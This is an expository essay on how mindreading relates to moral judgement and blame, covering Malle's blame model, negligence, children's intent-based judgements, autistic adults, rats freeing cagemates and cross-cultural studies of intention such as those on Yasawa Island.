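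Suppose a driver wants to get home as fast as possible, and the road ahead is empty. If we considered only her desires and her beliefs about the road, we would expect her to drive through a red light. We expect her to stop because drivers must stop at red lights. This prediction still depends on her mental states, since she will stop only if she notices that the light is red and accepts the rule, or at least fears a fine. Beliefs, desires and obligations interact in this way all the time, which is why Wellman and Miller want a single account of how people understand them. They hold that reasoning about mental states and reasoning about obligations both appear early in childhood, are universal, and are inseparable in children's understanding of people.

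The claim that they are inseparable is open to doubt. Clément, Bernard and Kaufmann (2011), in *Social cognition is not reducible to theory of mind*, conclude from two experiments that children can use rules to predict what others will do without thinking about their minds, much as a pedestrian expects cars to stop at a zebra crossing. The two views are compatible if small children start with rules alone and later learn that people can forget, misunderstand or defy them. Smetana et al. (2012) found that moral judgement and theory of mind influence each other during the preschool years, which suggests that neither is simply built on the other.

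An obligation is also a different sort of thing from a belief. The driver has to stop at the red light whether or not she has seen it. To predict what she will do, an observer needs to know what she thinks she must do. To criticise her for driving through, the observer also needs to know what she really had to do, and her thoughts don't settle that. Attributing an obligation to someone is therefore not in itself mindreading, even though people constantly combine the two. (A machine could store obligations separately from beliefs, and some of the robots discussed later do.)

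### How people get from a bad event to blame

In 2014, Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe published a theory of blame that puts obligations at its centre. They describe blame as the result of a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. For example, a driver called Tom might look down to read a message on his phone and knock a cyclist off her bike.

1. **Has something happened that violates a norm?** The cyclist is lying in the road with a broken arm, and people are not supposed to injure one another.
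2. **Did a person cause it?** Tom's car hit her. If a falling branch had knocked her down, there would be nobody to blame, at least until someone asked who looks after the trees.
3. **Did he do it intentionally?** Tom neither wanted to hit the cyclist nor expected to. Had he driven at her on purpose, the next question would be about his reasons.
4. **If it was intentional, what were his reasons?** He might have swerved into her because it was the only way to miss a child. That reason would reduce the blame or remove it. Wanting to frighten her would not.
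5. **If it was unintentional, should he have prevented it, and could he have?** Drivers have an obligation to watch the road, and Tom could have left his phone in his pocket. So people blame him, though less than if he had aimed at her.

The last question has two parts, and blame should decrease if the answer to either is no. A passenger who was also reading a message had no comparable duty to watch the road. If Tom had a seizure with no previous symptoms, he had the duty but could not have carried it out. If he had ignored his doctor's advice not to drive, people would look for the failure earlier, when he chose to drive.

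An experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated with 8,002 people illustrates this, although its inventors designed it for a different theory. Participants read that either a man knocked over a tray of glasses and hurt a baby, or a baby knocked over the tray and hurt a man. They rated the man's responsibility at 5.41 out of 7 and the baby's at 3.77. An adult can be careful around glasses, and people expect him to be. But participants also thought the man had acted more intentionally than the baby, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able and obliged to prevent harm. It is also a little strange that the baby's rating was so high.

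Voiklis and Malle think that different judgements use different amounts of this information. In their view, people decide whether an action is permissible mostly by checking the type of action against the norms, and the agent's mental states matter less. Judgements of wrongness depend more on the agent's mind, and judgements of blame use all of the information. Cushman's results don't support the claim about permissibility, since belief explained as much of the variation in his participants' ratings of permissibility as in their ratings of wrongness. Perhaps people treat "permissible" as a question about the rule when there is a clear one, and otherwise as another way of asking about wrongness.

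The sequence is easier to defend as a description of what people accept as grounds for blame than of how they think from moment to moment. Voiklis and Malle concede that a quick moral reaction sometimes taints people's views about whether an act was intentional, justified or preventable. They also say that detailed experiments on how the different judgements cause one another were lacking. They argue that blame stays roughly in order because other people object when it doesn't. If a bystander shouts that Tom tried to kill the cyclist, somebody will probably ask how the bystander knows. In studies by their research group, participants disapproved of overly intense criticism for mild offences and were more tolerant of criticism that was too gentle. This pressure works less well when the accused belongs to a group that nobody present likes.

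### Negligence and bad outcomes

Someone is negligent when they cause harm by failing to take the care they should have taken. Tom is a standard case, as is the guest who goes home in another woman's coat without checking the label. As with Grace, people may blame someone more after a bad outcome, partly because the outcome makes that person seem more careless.

Suppose a second driver, Sam, looks down at his phone on the same road for just as long as Tom, but meets no cyclist. If people blame Tom more than Sam, they may be reacting directly to the broken arm, or the crash may have convinced them that Tom took a bigger risk. According to Kupfer and colleagues, perceived negligence depends partly on how likely a bad outcome was and whether the person took appropriate care. People can easily revise both judgements once they know the outcome, so the same glance can seem harmless in Sam's case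 and reckless in Tom's.

Such revisions can be reasonable. Suppose half of all drivers are careless, and careless drivers hit somebody on 2 journeys in 100,000, while careful drivers do so on 1. If all we know about a driver is that he has just hit somebody, the odds that he is careless are two to one. But this inference depends on our not knowing how he drove. Once we know that Tom and Sam looked at their phones for the same length of time on the same road, we should learn almost nothing more from the crash about how careful Tom was. It would then be a mistake to blame Tom more for being more careless than Sam, and a judge who thinks he deserves more blame would have to argue that luck matters.

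Kneer and Machery's experiments suggested that inferred negligence explains only part of the effect of bad outcomes. Kupfer and colleagues report that Nobes and colleagues (2023), who think earlier work overlooked negligence, also found a direct effect of outcomes, especially on punishment. So inferred negligence probably explains more of the extra blame that Tom gets than of any extra punishment. Kupfer and colleagues also report that people between about 60 and 90 condemn accidents more harshly than younger adults do and infer more negligence. The older participants may have been applying a stricter standard of care rather than overlooking the driver's innocent intentions.

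Negligence is a difficult case for the claim that blame requires mindreading. Kupfer and colleagues count carelessness as a mental state, but Tom's fault was largely the absence of any thought about cyclists. They note that carelessness is easier to infer than intention, because people can see whether someone took precautions and rules often state which ones to take. A bystander who sees the phone in Tom's hand can tell that he broke the rule about phones without knowing anything about his thoughts. On Malle's theory, though, the bystander has to conclude that the collision was unintentional before asking whether Tom should have prevented it. To decide how much to blame him, the bystander would also want to know whether Tom had forgotten about the danger or had thought about it and read the message anyway.

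## Moral judgement and helping in children, autistic adults and animals

The adults who judged Grace and the chairman could all read minds, so their verdicts can't show what moral judgement would be like without mindreading. Young children and some autistic people are more informative because they find it harder than most adults to work out what others believe. Animals are relevant to a separate claim, that an agent who can't read minds can't act morally.

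We can't assume that any of these groups lacks mindreading altogether. Three-year-olds understand that people want things, many autistic adults pass false-belief tests, and researchers disagree about which animals, if any, attribute mental states. A moral ability found in one of these groups may therefore depend on whatever mindreading its members can do.

### Children who blame accidents

In work published in 1932, Jean Piaget asked children to compare someone who makes a large ink stain by accident with someone who makes a very small one on purpose. Young children thought the accident was worse, while older children thought the deliberate stain was. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) put the change at about age ten, since most of the children below that age called the well-meaning character naughtier. According to *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff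 and colleagues, 2013), Piaget thought that small children learn what is wrong from what adults punish, which is mostly damage, and that they begin to care about intentions when they cooperate with other children as equals.

Piaget's comparison makes young children look less interested in intentions than they are, because the accident does far more damage. A child who cared about both might still call it worse. When the outcome is unknown or the same in both stories, children as young as three use intentions in their judgements. Jambon and Smetana (2014) add that children of three or four think it is wrong to hit someone on purpose, and that they explain this by the harm it does. Most children that young would fail the Maxi test, so some moral judgement probably comes before an understanding of false belief. But a child who sees that someone hit on purpose is already attributing an intention.

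Understanding false beliefs matters more when judging somebody who causes harm by mistake. In *The accidental transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) told children about a boy who helps his teacher clear the tables and throws out a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. Their first experiment had 162 participants, aged about three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half. Those who failed a false-belief task were more likely to say the boy meant to do something bad. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed were also more willing to punish him.

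We would expect this if children need to understand the boy's mistake before they can excuse him, but there are other explanations. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* points out that false-belief tasks also call on executive functions, the general skills of holding information in mind and suppressing a tempting response. A child with weak executive functions might fail the task and also be unable to disregard the lost cupcake when judging the boy.

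Understanding the mistake doesn't seem to be enough, either. Most of the five-year-olds knew what the boy thought was in the bag, yet they rated his intention as neutral. Children usually didn't say he meant well until they were seven or eight. Ochoa, Rodini and Moses suggest in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* that some children may not have assumed he would have kept the bag if he had known about the cupcake. In their own stories, the characters state their intentions. For example, Bobby says he wants to make Jacob happy by giving him the container with a kitten in it. While Bobby is away, the kitten and a skunk switch places, so he gives Jacob the wrong container.

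In their first study, with 64 children, five-year-olds who understood Bobby's mistake rated him nicer when he meant well than when he meant harm, but four-year-olds who understood it generally did not. In a second study, with 109 children and a simpler task, the four-year-olds made this distinction too. This fits Proft and Rakoczy's (2018) conclusion that children can use false beliefs in their moral judgements but often don't, because the tasks require too many inferences.

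The children found it harder to decide what should happen to Bobby. In both studies, even those who understood his mistake had trouble basing rewards and punishments on his intentions. Only 39% of the reasons they gave for these decisions mentioned mental states, the same proportion as among children who didn't understand the mistake. Among adults, the proportion was 88%.

### Naughtiness before punishment

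Cushman and colleagues studied this difference between judging and punishing in 293 children aged four to eight, recruited at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, and Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The researchers checked that the child knew what each boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether each was a bad, naughty boy and whether he should be punished.

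The table gives the children's answers to the first question they heard about the first story, before any other answer could influence them.

| | Yes, he is naughty | Yes, he should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

Like the adults in Cushman's earlier experiments, the children gave more weight to the outcome when judging punishment than when judging naughtiness. This difference grew with age. One measure of it adds how much more often children punished accidents than called them naughty to how much more often they called attempts naughty than punished them. There was no difference at age four, but it was 26 percentage points at five, 36 at six, 42 at seven and 46 at eight.

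The result for four-year-olds is the least secure, because the researchers had to discard 28% of the children's responses for wrong answers about the story. In a preliminary check with simpler stories, the most common mistake was to deny that a boy who broke a mirror on purpose had wanted to break it. Apparently some four-year-olds find it hard to believe that anyone would want to do that.

Cushman and colleagues argue that better mindreading can't fully explain the pattern. A child needs to know the same facts about Jack's mind to answer either question by his intentions, so better mindreading should change both answers together. Instead, children seem to acquire a new idea of wrongness that depends on intentions, and this later limits what they are willing to punish. Older children punished accidents less, but age made no further difference once the researchers controlled for whether each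 child thought the character was naughty. Age still made a difference to judgements of naughtiness when the researchers controlled for punishment instead. Across both stories, 52% of children wanted to punish the accident when asked about punishment first, but only 30% did when asked about naughtiness first. Answering the punishment question first had almost no effect on whether they thought the character was naughty.

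The order effect is the better evidence because the researchers assigned the order at random. The age analysis compares different children at one time, so it can't show that any child changed her mind about naughtiness before changing it about punishment.

The children may also have understood more about minds than their answers about punishment suggest. Nobes and colleagues asked children who had judged punishment by the outcome what should happen if a girl's parents found out that she had tried to hit an animal. Most now said that the parents should tell her off. Perhaps they had first assumed that the parents would never know. If so, some answers that seem to ignore intentions come from thinking about what parents know, which is itself mindreading. When Nobes and colleagues reworded the question about wrongness, even four- and five-year-olds gave about equal weight to intention and outcome.

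Most of these studies also ask children what should happen to characters in stories. In *Cognitive and affective processes in children’s third-party punishment*, Arini et al. (2025) instead let 123 children aged five to eleven, in Colombia and Spain, punish people for disloyal and unfair acts that the children thought were real. These children, too, began to punish failed attempts more harshly than accidents.

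Another finding counts against the idea that young children care only about outcomes. In the first story they heard, about 70% of the children in Boston condemned the failed attempt, and this proportion barely changed between the ages of four and eight. Only their judgements of accidents changed. Cushman and colleagues suggest that small children have an early negative reaction to bad acts, perhaps including any act with a malicious aim. Cliff's throw would trigger this reaction. When Jack breaks the mirror, though, young children don't yet count the absence of a malicious aim in his favour, and they count the damage against him. If this is right, to excuse someone a child must not only notice bad intentions but also treat their absence as a reason not to condemn.

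### Moral judgement in autistic people

Researchers began to link autism with mindreading in 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a false-belief task to three groups of children. *Como a teoria da mente e a cognição moral interagem?* (Perera and Stein, 2016) reports that 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 20% of the autistic children did. Autistic people vary widely, however, and many pass such tests when they are older.

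James Blair used this to test whether moral judgement needs mindreading. Most children distinguish moral rules, such as the one against hitting, from conventions, such as the one against talking in class. They say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would not. Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children made the same distinction, including those who failed false-belief tasks.

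*Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* (Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia, 2006) tested whether the children were simply reacting to the victim's distress by adding stories in which someone gets upset for no good reason. For example, a child might cry because a playmate is eating a biscuit that belongs to the playmate. Neither the autistic children nor typically developing preschoolers condemned the person who had caused the tears. So the autistic children, who had severe difficulties with mindreading, could apparently still tell when the upset person had a legitimate complaint.

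These results show that basic moral judgement doesn't require success on false-belief tasks. It may still require some mindreading, since recognising that a victim is upset involves attributing an emotion. The stories also don't separate intentions from outcomes, since both are bad when one child hits another. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, suggest that autistic children may rely on consequences and other external facts rather than mental states.

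Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, used stories that do separate the two, with the same design as Grace's coffee. ("High-functioning" is the researchers' term for autistic people without an intellectual disability.) The autistic participants did as well as other adults on a false-belief task. They also judged neutral acts, failed attempts and intentional harms much as other adults did, but judged accidents more harshly. Other adults judged failed attempts clearly worse than accidents, while the autistic group didn't reliably distinguish them. The study had at most two dozen autistic participants, too few to show how common this pattern is.

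Perhaps the participants had trouble with mindreading that the false-belief task didn't reveal. Frith has suggested that some autistic people pass such tests by working out the answer logically, without an intuitive sense of what others think. Perera and Stein cite a 2009 study in which adults with Asperger's syndrome answered false-belief questions correctly but didn't look in advance towards where the mistaken person would search. However, looking measures have since proved hard to interpret, at least in toddlers. Trouble with beliefs should also have made the participants more lenient about failed attempts, and they were not.

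Moran and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that autistic adults know what the agent believed but have difficulty integrating it with the outcome. This explanation fits the results better, as it does for distracted adults, because an innocent belief conflicts with a serious harm only in accidents. But similar ratings of attempted harm could come from different mental processes, and Buon and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether autistic people use the same ones as others do.

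In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) gave autistic adults moral dilemmas about harming one person for a greater overall benefit. Their answers were typical, but closer analysis showed that two opposite tendencies were cancelling out. Autistic traits made people less willing to do the harm, while alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, made them more willing.

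A third possibility, suggested by Kupfer and colleagues, is that autistic people who condemn accidents do so because they place a higher priority on taking care, rather than because of a deficit. A participant could understand that Grace thought the powder was sugar and still think that nobody should spoon unidentified powder into a drink in a chemical factory. Young children may have a similar priority, since they judge accidents more harshly when someone was careless. But Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence about how autistic people judge negligence. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the precautions Grace takes. If she reads the label, asks a technician and tastes the powder herself, people who object to carelessness should excuse her, while people who have trouble integrating her belief with the death should still condemn her.

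Kupfer and colleagues report that in a 2019 study by Francesco Margoni and colleagues, young autistic children based their judgements on intentions much as other children do when mental states were made very noticeable. This counts against a general inability to use intentions. It fits the idea that autistic people sometimes miss subtle cues, and also the idea that integration takes effort and clearer information makes it easier. A different priority explains the result less well, because someone who cares mainly about precautions has no obvious reason to become more lenient when the good intention is easier to see. But the clearer presentation might also have made the character seem more careful, and results from young children may not apply to the adults in Moran's study.

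Perera and Stein warn against inferring too much from tasks that combine several abilities. A person may do poorly on a story about an accident because of difficulty with mindreading, moral evaluation or something else, such as memory, and researchers need to test each separately to identify the cause. Describing an unusual judgement as a deficit also assumes that the usual judgement is correct. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues designed their study with autistic people and aimed to describe differences rather than deficits (*Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, 2022). They start from the observation that autistic and non-autistic people's moral judgements are mostly similar.

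### Whether helping requires mindreading

Someone who can't judge an accident properly may still comfort a friend who is hurt. In 2001 the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that even comforting someone requires some mindreading. Monsó replies to him in *Morality without mindreading* with the example of Higgins, who gets upset whenever he sees Jane crying. She later imagines Higgins as a dog.

If Higgins has merely caught Jane's emotion, as one baby may start crying because another is, then on Nichols's view her crying is like bad music to him. He wants it to stop, and leaving the room would work as well as comforting her. But people often help when it would be easier to walk away. Nichols explains this by saying they represent the other person as distressed, and would still have this thought if they left. The Concern Mechanism is his name for the process that turns the thought into a motive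 to help.

Monsó answers that Higgins's distress can be about Jane without being about her mind. Higgins is upset specifically that she is crying, and he can stay upset about it after he has left the room. Nichols had considered this possibility and objected that people who know the signs of distress are superficial may still catch the emotion but lose the motive to help. For example, an actor's sobs can make us sad without making us want to rescue him. Monsó replies that only a mindreader could know that the signs are superficial, since a dog that has no idea of feelings behind the crying can't discover that they are missing.

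She also doubts that thinking about someone's distress keeps the motive going as reliably as Nichols suggests. Viewers who hear about a tragedy on the news sometimes change the channel to avoid spoiling their dinner, and soon stop thinking about the victims. So Nichols can't reject Higgins's motive just because Higgins might sometimes walk away, though Nichols may still be right about why people help.

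Florian Cova argued in 2013 that an agent helps for good reasons only if it cares about the one it helps. Caring, in his view, means understanding that the other has interests and valuing the protection of those interests for its own sake. This understanding requires what he calls "a bit of theory of mind". Cova wanted to show that animals can be moral agents without making moral judgements. Monsó thinks he fails, because valuing someone's interests seems to involve judging, perhaps unconsciously, that protecting them is good.

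She prefers the philosopher Mark Rowlands's distinction between moral subjects, who sometimes act from moral motives, and moral agents, who can also be held responsible for what they do. A small child who bullies others may be acting badly even if he is too young to deserve blame. Higgins could likewise be a moral subject without being an agent who deserves praise.

His motive would be what Monsó calls minimal moral empathy. A creature has this if it can detect distress behaviour in others, and if detecting it reliably causes the creature to catch the emotion. The resulting emotion must be directed at the other's distress behaviour and include an urge to do something friendly towards the other. The definition does not require the creature to think about mental states.

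It is harder to show that such an emotion is moral. Monsó's main argument is that it responds to something morally important. A vacuum cleaner might also distress Higgins, but its noise doesn't matter morally, whereas crying is a fairly reliable sign of suffering. She says his emotion "tracks" the proposition that this creature's distress is bad, meaning that the proposition is true if his emotion is appropriate to the situation. Higgins can't think this proposition, but he experiences the crying as bad and feels moved to help. If Jane is only crying at a sad film, his emotion is misguided but still a moral one. Monsó adds that people who comfort someone rarely think that distress is bad as they do it, and we don't consider their help less moral for that.

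A critic might reply that Higgins cares about Jane's behaviour rather than about Jane. If his emotion is directed only at her behaviour, then stopping her sobs by putting a cushion over her face should satisfy him as well as comforting her would. Monsó's definition excludes a dog like that, because the urge must be a friendly one. But she allows that the friendliness may come from instinct or past learning, and it isn't obvious that a friendly habit set off by crying amounts to concern for Jane. However, human concern presumably comes partly from instinct too.

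If a moral motive has to be about another's suffering, it requires mindreading almost by definition. Monsó shows that one can coherently hold instead that a moral motive need only respond reliably to signs of suffering. This is enough for her purpose, because Nichols and Cova claimed that the connection between moral motives and mindreading was necessary. Monsó claims only that at least one moral motive doesn't require mindreading, and accepts that a creature without mindreading couldn't refrain from an act because it would make someone suffer. She also finds it plausible, and well supported by the evidence, that people's moral judgements involve mindreading.

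### Rats that free their companions

Monsó takes no position on whether any animal has minimal moral empathy, but she cites experiments on rats among the evidence of something like moral behaviour in animals. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with its cagemate trapped in a tube, which had a door that opened from the outside. Over several sessions, free rats learned to open the door. They didn't open tubes that were empty or contained an object. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both and usually shared the chocolate. In 2015 Nobuya Sato and colleagues reported that rats would also open a door to let a cagemate out of a pool of water.

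But helping isn't necessarily moral. Monsó describes ants that free trapped nestmates, probably in response to a chemical signal and without feeling anything. Natural selection can favour behaviour that benefits others even if the animal has no interest in their welfare. A rat learns to open the door over several sessions, so its behaviour is more flexible than a fixed response to a chemical, but it may still open the door for its own benefit.

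A rat may free a cagemate because it wants company, as Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014. Bartal's team had found that rats kept opening the door even when the released cagemate could only go into a separate space, which seems to count against this explanation. But a rat that had already learned to open the door for company might have continued out of habit. A desire for company also doesn't easily explain Sato's finding that rats were less interested in opening the door when the other side was dry, unless a wet, struggling cagemate attracts more attention.

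The free rat may also want to end its own discomfort. A trapped rat can give alarm calls, and opening the door may be the best way to stop them. In a 2016 experiment by Bartal's group, rats given an anti-anxiety drug didn't free their cagemates, although they still opened a tube to get chocolate. This suggests that the free rat's own distress helps motivate it. But Higgins is distressed too, so we can't tell from this result whether the rat is upset about its companion or just wants the unpleasant experience to end.

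Nichols's argument suggests a way to test whether a rat frees a trapped companion out of concern or to relieve its own distress. A rat in a closed arena can't get away from the trapped one, so researchers could add an exit. A rat that only wanted relief should leave. If it stayed to free the other rat, and got no company by doing so, concern would become a more plausible explanation. That still wouldn't prove that moral behaviour is possible without mindreading, because the rat might have stayed because it recognised that its companion was distressed.

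## Ten societies that weigh intentions differently

Nearly all the people who judged Grace, the chairman and the boy with the cupcake live in large industrial societies. If mature moral judgement needs mindreading, intentions should also matter to people who grew up with very different laws and customs. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared 322 people in ten societies. Two were Western, one in Los Angeles and one in Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. The other eight were small traditional societies that live by foraging, herding or growing food: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji.

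Each participant heard four short stories in which a man took someone's bag, hit someone, poisoned a village's water or ate a forbidden food. In some stories, the researchers stated whether he acted on purpose or by accident, for instance because he mistook the bag for his own. In others, they left this out but gave him a motive for or against the act, such as having seen that the bag held expensive things or nothing of value. The two methods had similar effects, so the researchers combined them into "high intent" and "low intent". Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

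Across all ten societies, doing the act deliberately rather than accidentally multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 5. If half of a group would call the accidental act very bad, about 83% would say the same of the deliberate one. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for eating the forbidden food.

Intention made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba and the Yasawans, it made no statistically significant difference overall. The contrast was sharpest for theft and poisoning, where intention mattered a great deal in the two Western places but little or not at all to the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. In some societies, people judged a man who put insecticide in the water about as bad if he believed it was safe as if he knew it was poison. But apart from the Yasawans, who numbered 66, the societies averaged only about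 28 participants each, so the Himba result can't rule out a modest effect of intention.

In a second set of stories, a man hits someone, and his excuse differs from story to story. Everywhere, people were much more lenient if he was defending himself, or if the other person stood between him and a bucket he needed to put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people even approved of the self-defence. People in those two places also made large allowances if he was insane, or if he joined a play fight that he thought was real. Neither excuse helped him at all in Yasawa. A sincere belief that it is good to hit weak people to toughen them up did not excuse him in any society.

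In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2016) doubts that such ratings are comparable. The Yasawans rated all four offences in the first set with the same mildness, and he suspects that they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas Yasawans know nearly everyone around them and are more tolerant of stealing from outsiders, such as tourist resorts. Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. A habit of pointing to the middle can't fully explain the Yasawans' answers, because they used the scale to distinguish self-defence from an unprovoked blow.

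### Opacity of mind

In several Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what someone else is thinking, and they may consider it rude to guess aloud. Anthropologists call this "opacity of mind". *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea. When a child mentions what somebody feels, adults correct the child by naming the visible behaviour instead, such as crying rather than sadness.

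People who accept the doctrine still read minds. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, discuss Alan Rumsey's fieldwork among the Ku Waru, also in Papua New Guinea. In legal disputes, Ku Waru speakers almost never attribute a particular thought to anyone, and argue that only God could know a person's reasons. Yet parents and children there talk about lying and deceit much more than comparable North American families do. Rumsey concludes that the doctrine is a warning not to trust what people say about their own intentions, and following that warning requires thinking about minds.

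*Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the doctrine affects moral judgement by comparing 151 Yasawans, who accept it, with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 North Americans, who don't. Indo-Fijians are mostly descended from labourers whom the British brought from India. Like the Yasawans, they depend heavily on their relatives, so comparing these two groups helps to separate the effect of the doctrine from that of a general emphasis on community. The stories had the same design as the one about Grace's coffee. The table gives differences in points on a five-point scale.

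| | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is a failed attempt, compared with an accident? | 0.20 better | 0.85 worse | 0.50 worse |
| How much punishment does it deserve, compared with an accident? | 0.15 less | 0.55 more | 0.46 more |
| How bad is intentional harm, compared with an accident? | 0.29 worse | 1.36 worse | 0.66 worse |
| How much punishment does it deserve, compared with an accident? | 0.39 more | 1.18 more | 0.40 more |

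Only the Yasawans thought the accident was worse than the failed attempt, although the difference was small and, for punishment, barely reliable. They still considered intentions, and wanted almost the same amount of extra punishment for intentional harm as the North Americans did.

The Yasawans also seem to have doubted that the accidents were accidents. They rated them midway between "on purpose" and "by accident", more than a point closer to "on purpose" than the other groups did, even though the stories stated what the person knew or wanted. McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may suspect a hidden motive behind any harmful act, and note that Yasawans believe in sorcery that causes illness and death. If so, they judged the accidents severely partly because they attributed a worse state of mind to the person.

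In a second experiment, the team tried to change how much attention people paid to thoughts. Before each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them, and said whether God would reward or punish them. The Yasawans also did this for their ancestor spirits. Yasawans who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than those who had listed actions, and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment. The Canadians' judgements didn't change significantly.

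The researchers conclude that Yasawans can easily use intentions but don't usually have them in mind when they judge. But the task asked whether God punishes thoughts, so it may instead have reminded people that a wicked intention is itself an offence. That would make failed attempts seem worse without making accidents seem more forgivable. If the task had worked by drawing attention to minds in general, it should also have made people more lenient about accidents, but the Yasawans' ratings of accidents didn't change significantly. The statistical evidence is also limited, because the task's effect differed reliably between the two groups only for ratings of badness, not punishment.

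### Strict liability and the guilty mind

Western legal systems often treat intentions as decisive, but they also contain rules that ignore them. To convict someone of murder, a prosecutor has to prove a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which distinguishes murder from manslaughter. Under strict liability, a court can convict someone or make them pay without that proof. For example, Kupfer and colleagues explain that dog owners in many British and American jurisdictions were once not liable for a dog's first bite, because they had no reason to think the dog was dangerous. Many of these jurisdictions now hold owners liable for the first bite too, whatever they knew.

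This change would not mean that the inhabitants had become worse at reading minds, because lawmakers have practical reasons for strict liability. It gives the people best placed to prevent a harm more reason to be careful, and it saves courts from having to prove what someone was thinking. People can also be made to pay without being blamed. Barrett and Saxe point out that American courts can order compensation without finding that anyone behaved badly, but award punitive damages only for something like reckless indifference.

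Similar rules exist in many small societies. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 146 societies and found enough information about strict liability to classify 38. Sixteen clearly had it, ten were intermediate and twelve showed no sign of it. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, for instance, a victim's clan took revenge whether or not the killing was intentional. Most of the evidence concerns deaths, though, and a society that disregards intent in killings may still consider it in other cases.

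In Madagascar, attitudes to unintended wrongs differ greatly between offences. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that many Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple didn't know they were related. But someone who kills a neighbour's chicken by accident owes only an apology and a replacement, while someone who does it on purpose has to face a village assembly and pay punitive damages. Astuti and Bloch argue that people understand that intention affects blame even in cases of incest, but are more troubled by what such acts do to society.

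Barrett and Saxe therefore think it is a mistake to rank whole cultures by their interest in minds. They think most of the variation lies between situations within each society, and point out that the interaction between society and type of offence explained about twice as much variation in the 2016 ratings as the interaction between society and intention. But the first interaction measures how seriously each society takes each offence, whatever the intention. The relevant measure is how much the effect of intention varied, and its variance was almost the same across societies (0.26) as across offences (0.25), so the data don't show that situations matter more than cultures.

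### Purity violations

Researchers have often claimed that intentions matter less for violations of bodily purity, such as incest and eating taboo foods. One proposed reason is that disgust evolved to protect us from infection, and someone who has touched something contaminated is dangerous whether or not they meant to. The results from the ten societies seem to fit this claim, since intention mattered least for eating forbidden food.

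Kupfer and colleagues dispute the claim. They cite three newer studies in which people received equivalent information about intent in the disgusting and the harmful cases. Intent counted equally in both, even in Iran, where purity is an important value. (Kupfer co-wrote two of the studies.) They also argue that the infection theory rests on a confusion between disgust and moral judgement. Watching one person stab another would horrify us even if it were an accident, but our opinion of the person who did it would depend greatly on whether it was intentional.

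The food story isn't strong evidence against them. Participants thought it did less harm than any of the other offences, and Sperber points out that in societies without food taboos the researchers substituted a disgusting food and assumed that eating it was a moral matter. If people see nothing wrong with eating something on purpose, they have no reason to judge someone less harshly for eating it by mistake.

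### Mindreading as a matter of costs and benefits

Kupfer and colleagues try to explain this variation by what people gain and lose from thinking about a wrongdoer's mind. On their account, we first decide, usually without noticing, whether and how hard to look for evidence about the person's mental states. We then decide how much this evidence should count. Looking takes effort, and our conclusions may be wrong or start a quarrel. But looking also helps us learn whom to trust and avoid losing a good friend over an accident. When we can't choose whom we deal with, knowing whom to trust is less useful, and punishing every harm may be a simpler way to prevent further harm.

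This explains why distracted adults judge accidents more harshly, and why strict liability is common where fines are small and states of mind are hard to prove. It also explains why people blame someone much less for a harm outside that person's control, but don't reduce their praise for a lucky benefit in the same way. Mistaken praise does very little harm compared with mistaken blame, which can provoke retaliation.

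Curtin and colleagues used similar reasoning to make a more specific prediction, that intentions would count for less where kinship dominates social life. Suppose a member of one clan kills a member of another. Both clans can see who died, but each will believe its own side about whether the killer meant it, and in a community built on kinship there may be no neutral party to decide. A rule that ignores intentions avoids the argument. The results from the ten societies matched the prediction, but a correlation across ten societies is weak evidence, because one or two unusual places can produce it. The Indo-Fijians also fit this explanation poorly, because they rely on their relatives and yet distinguished failed attempts from accidents more sharply than the North Americans did.

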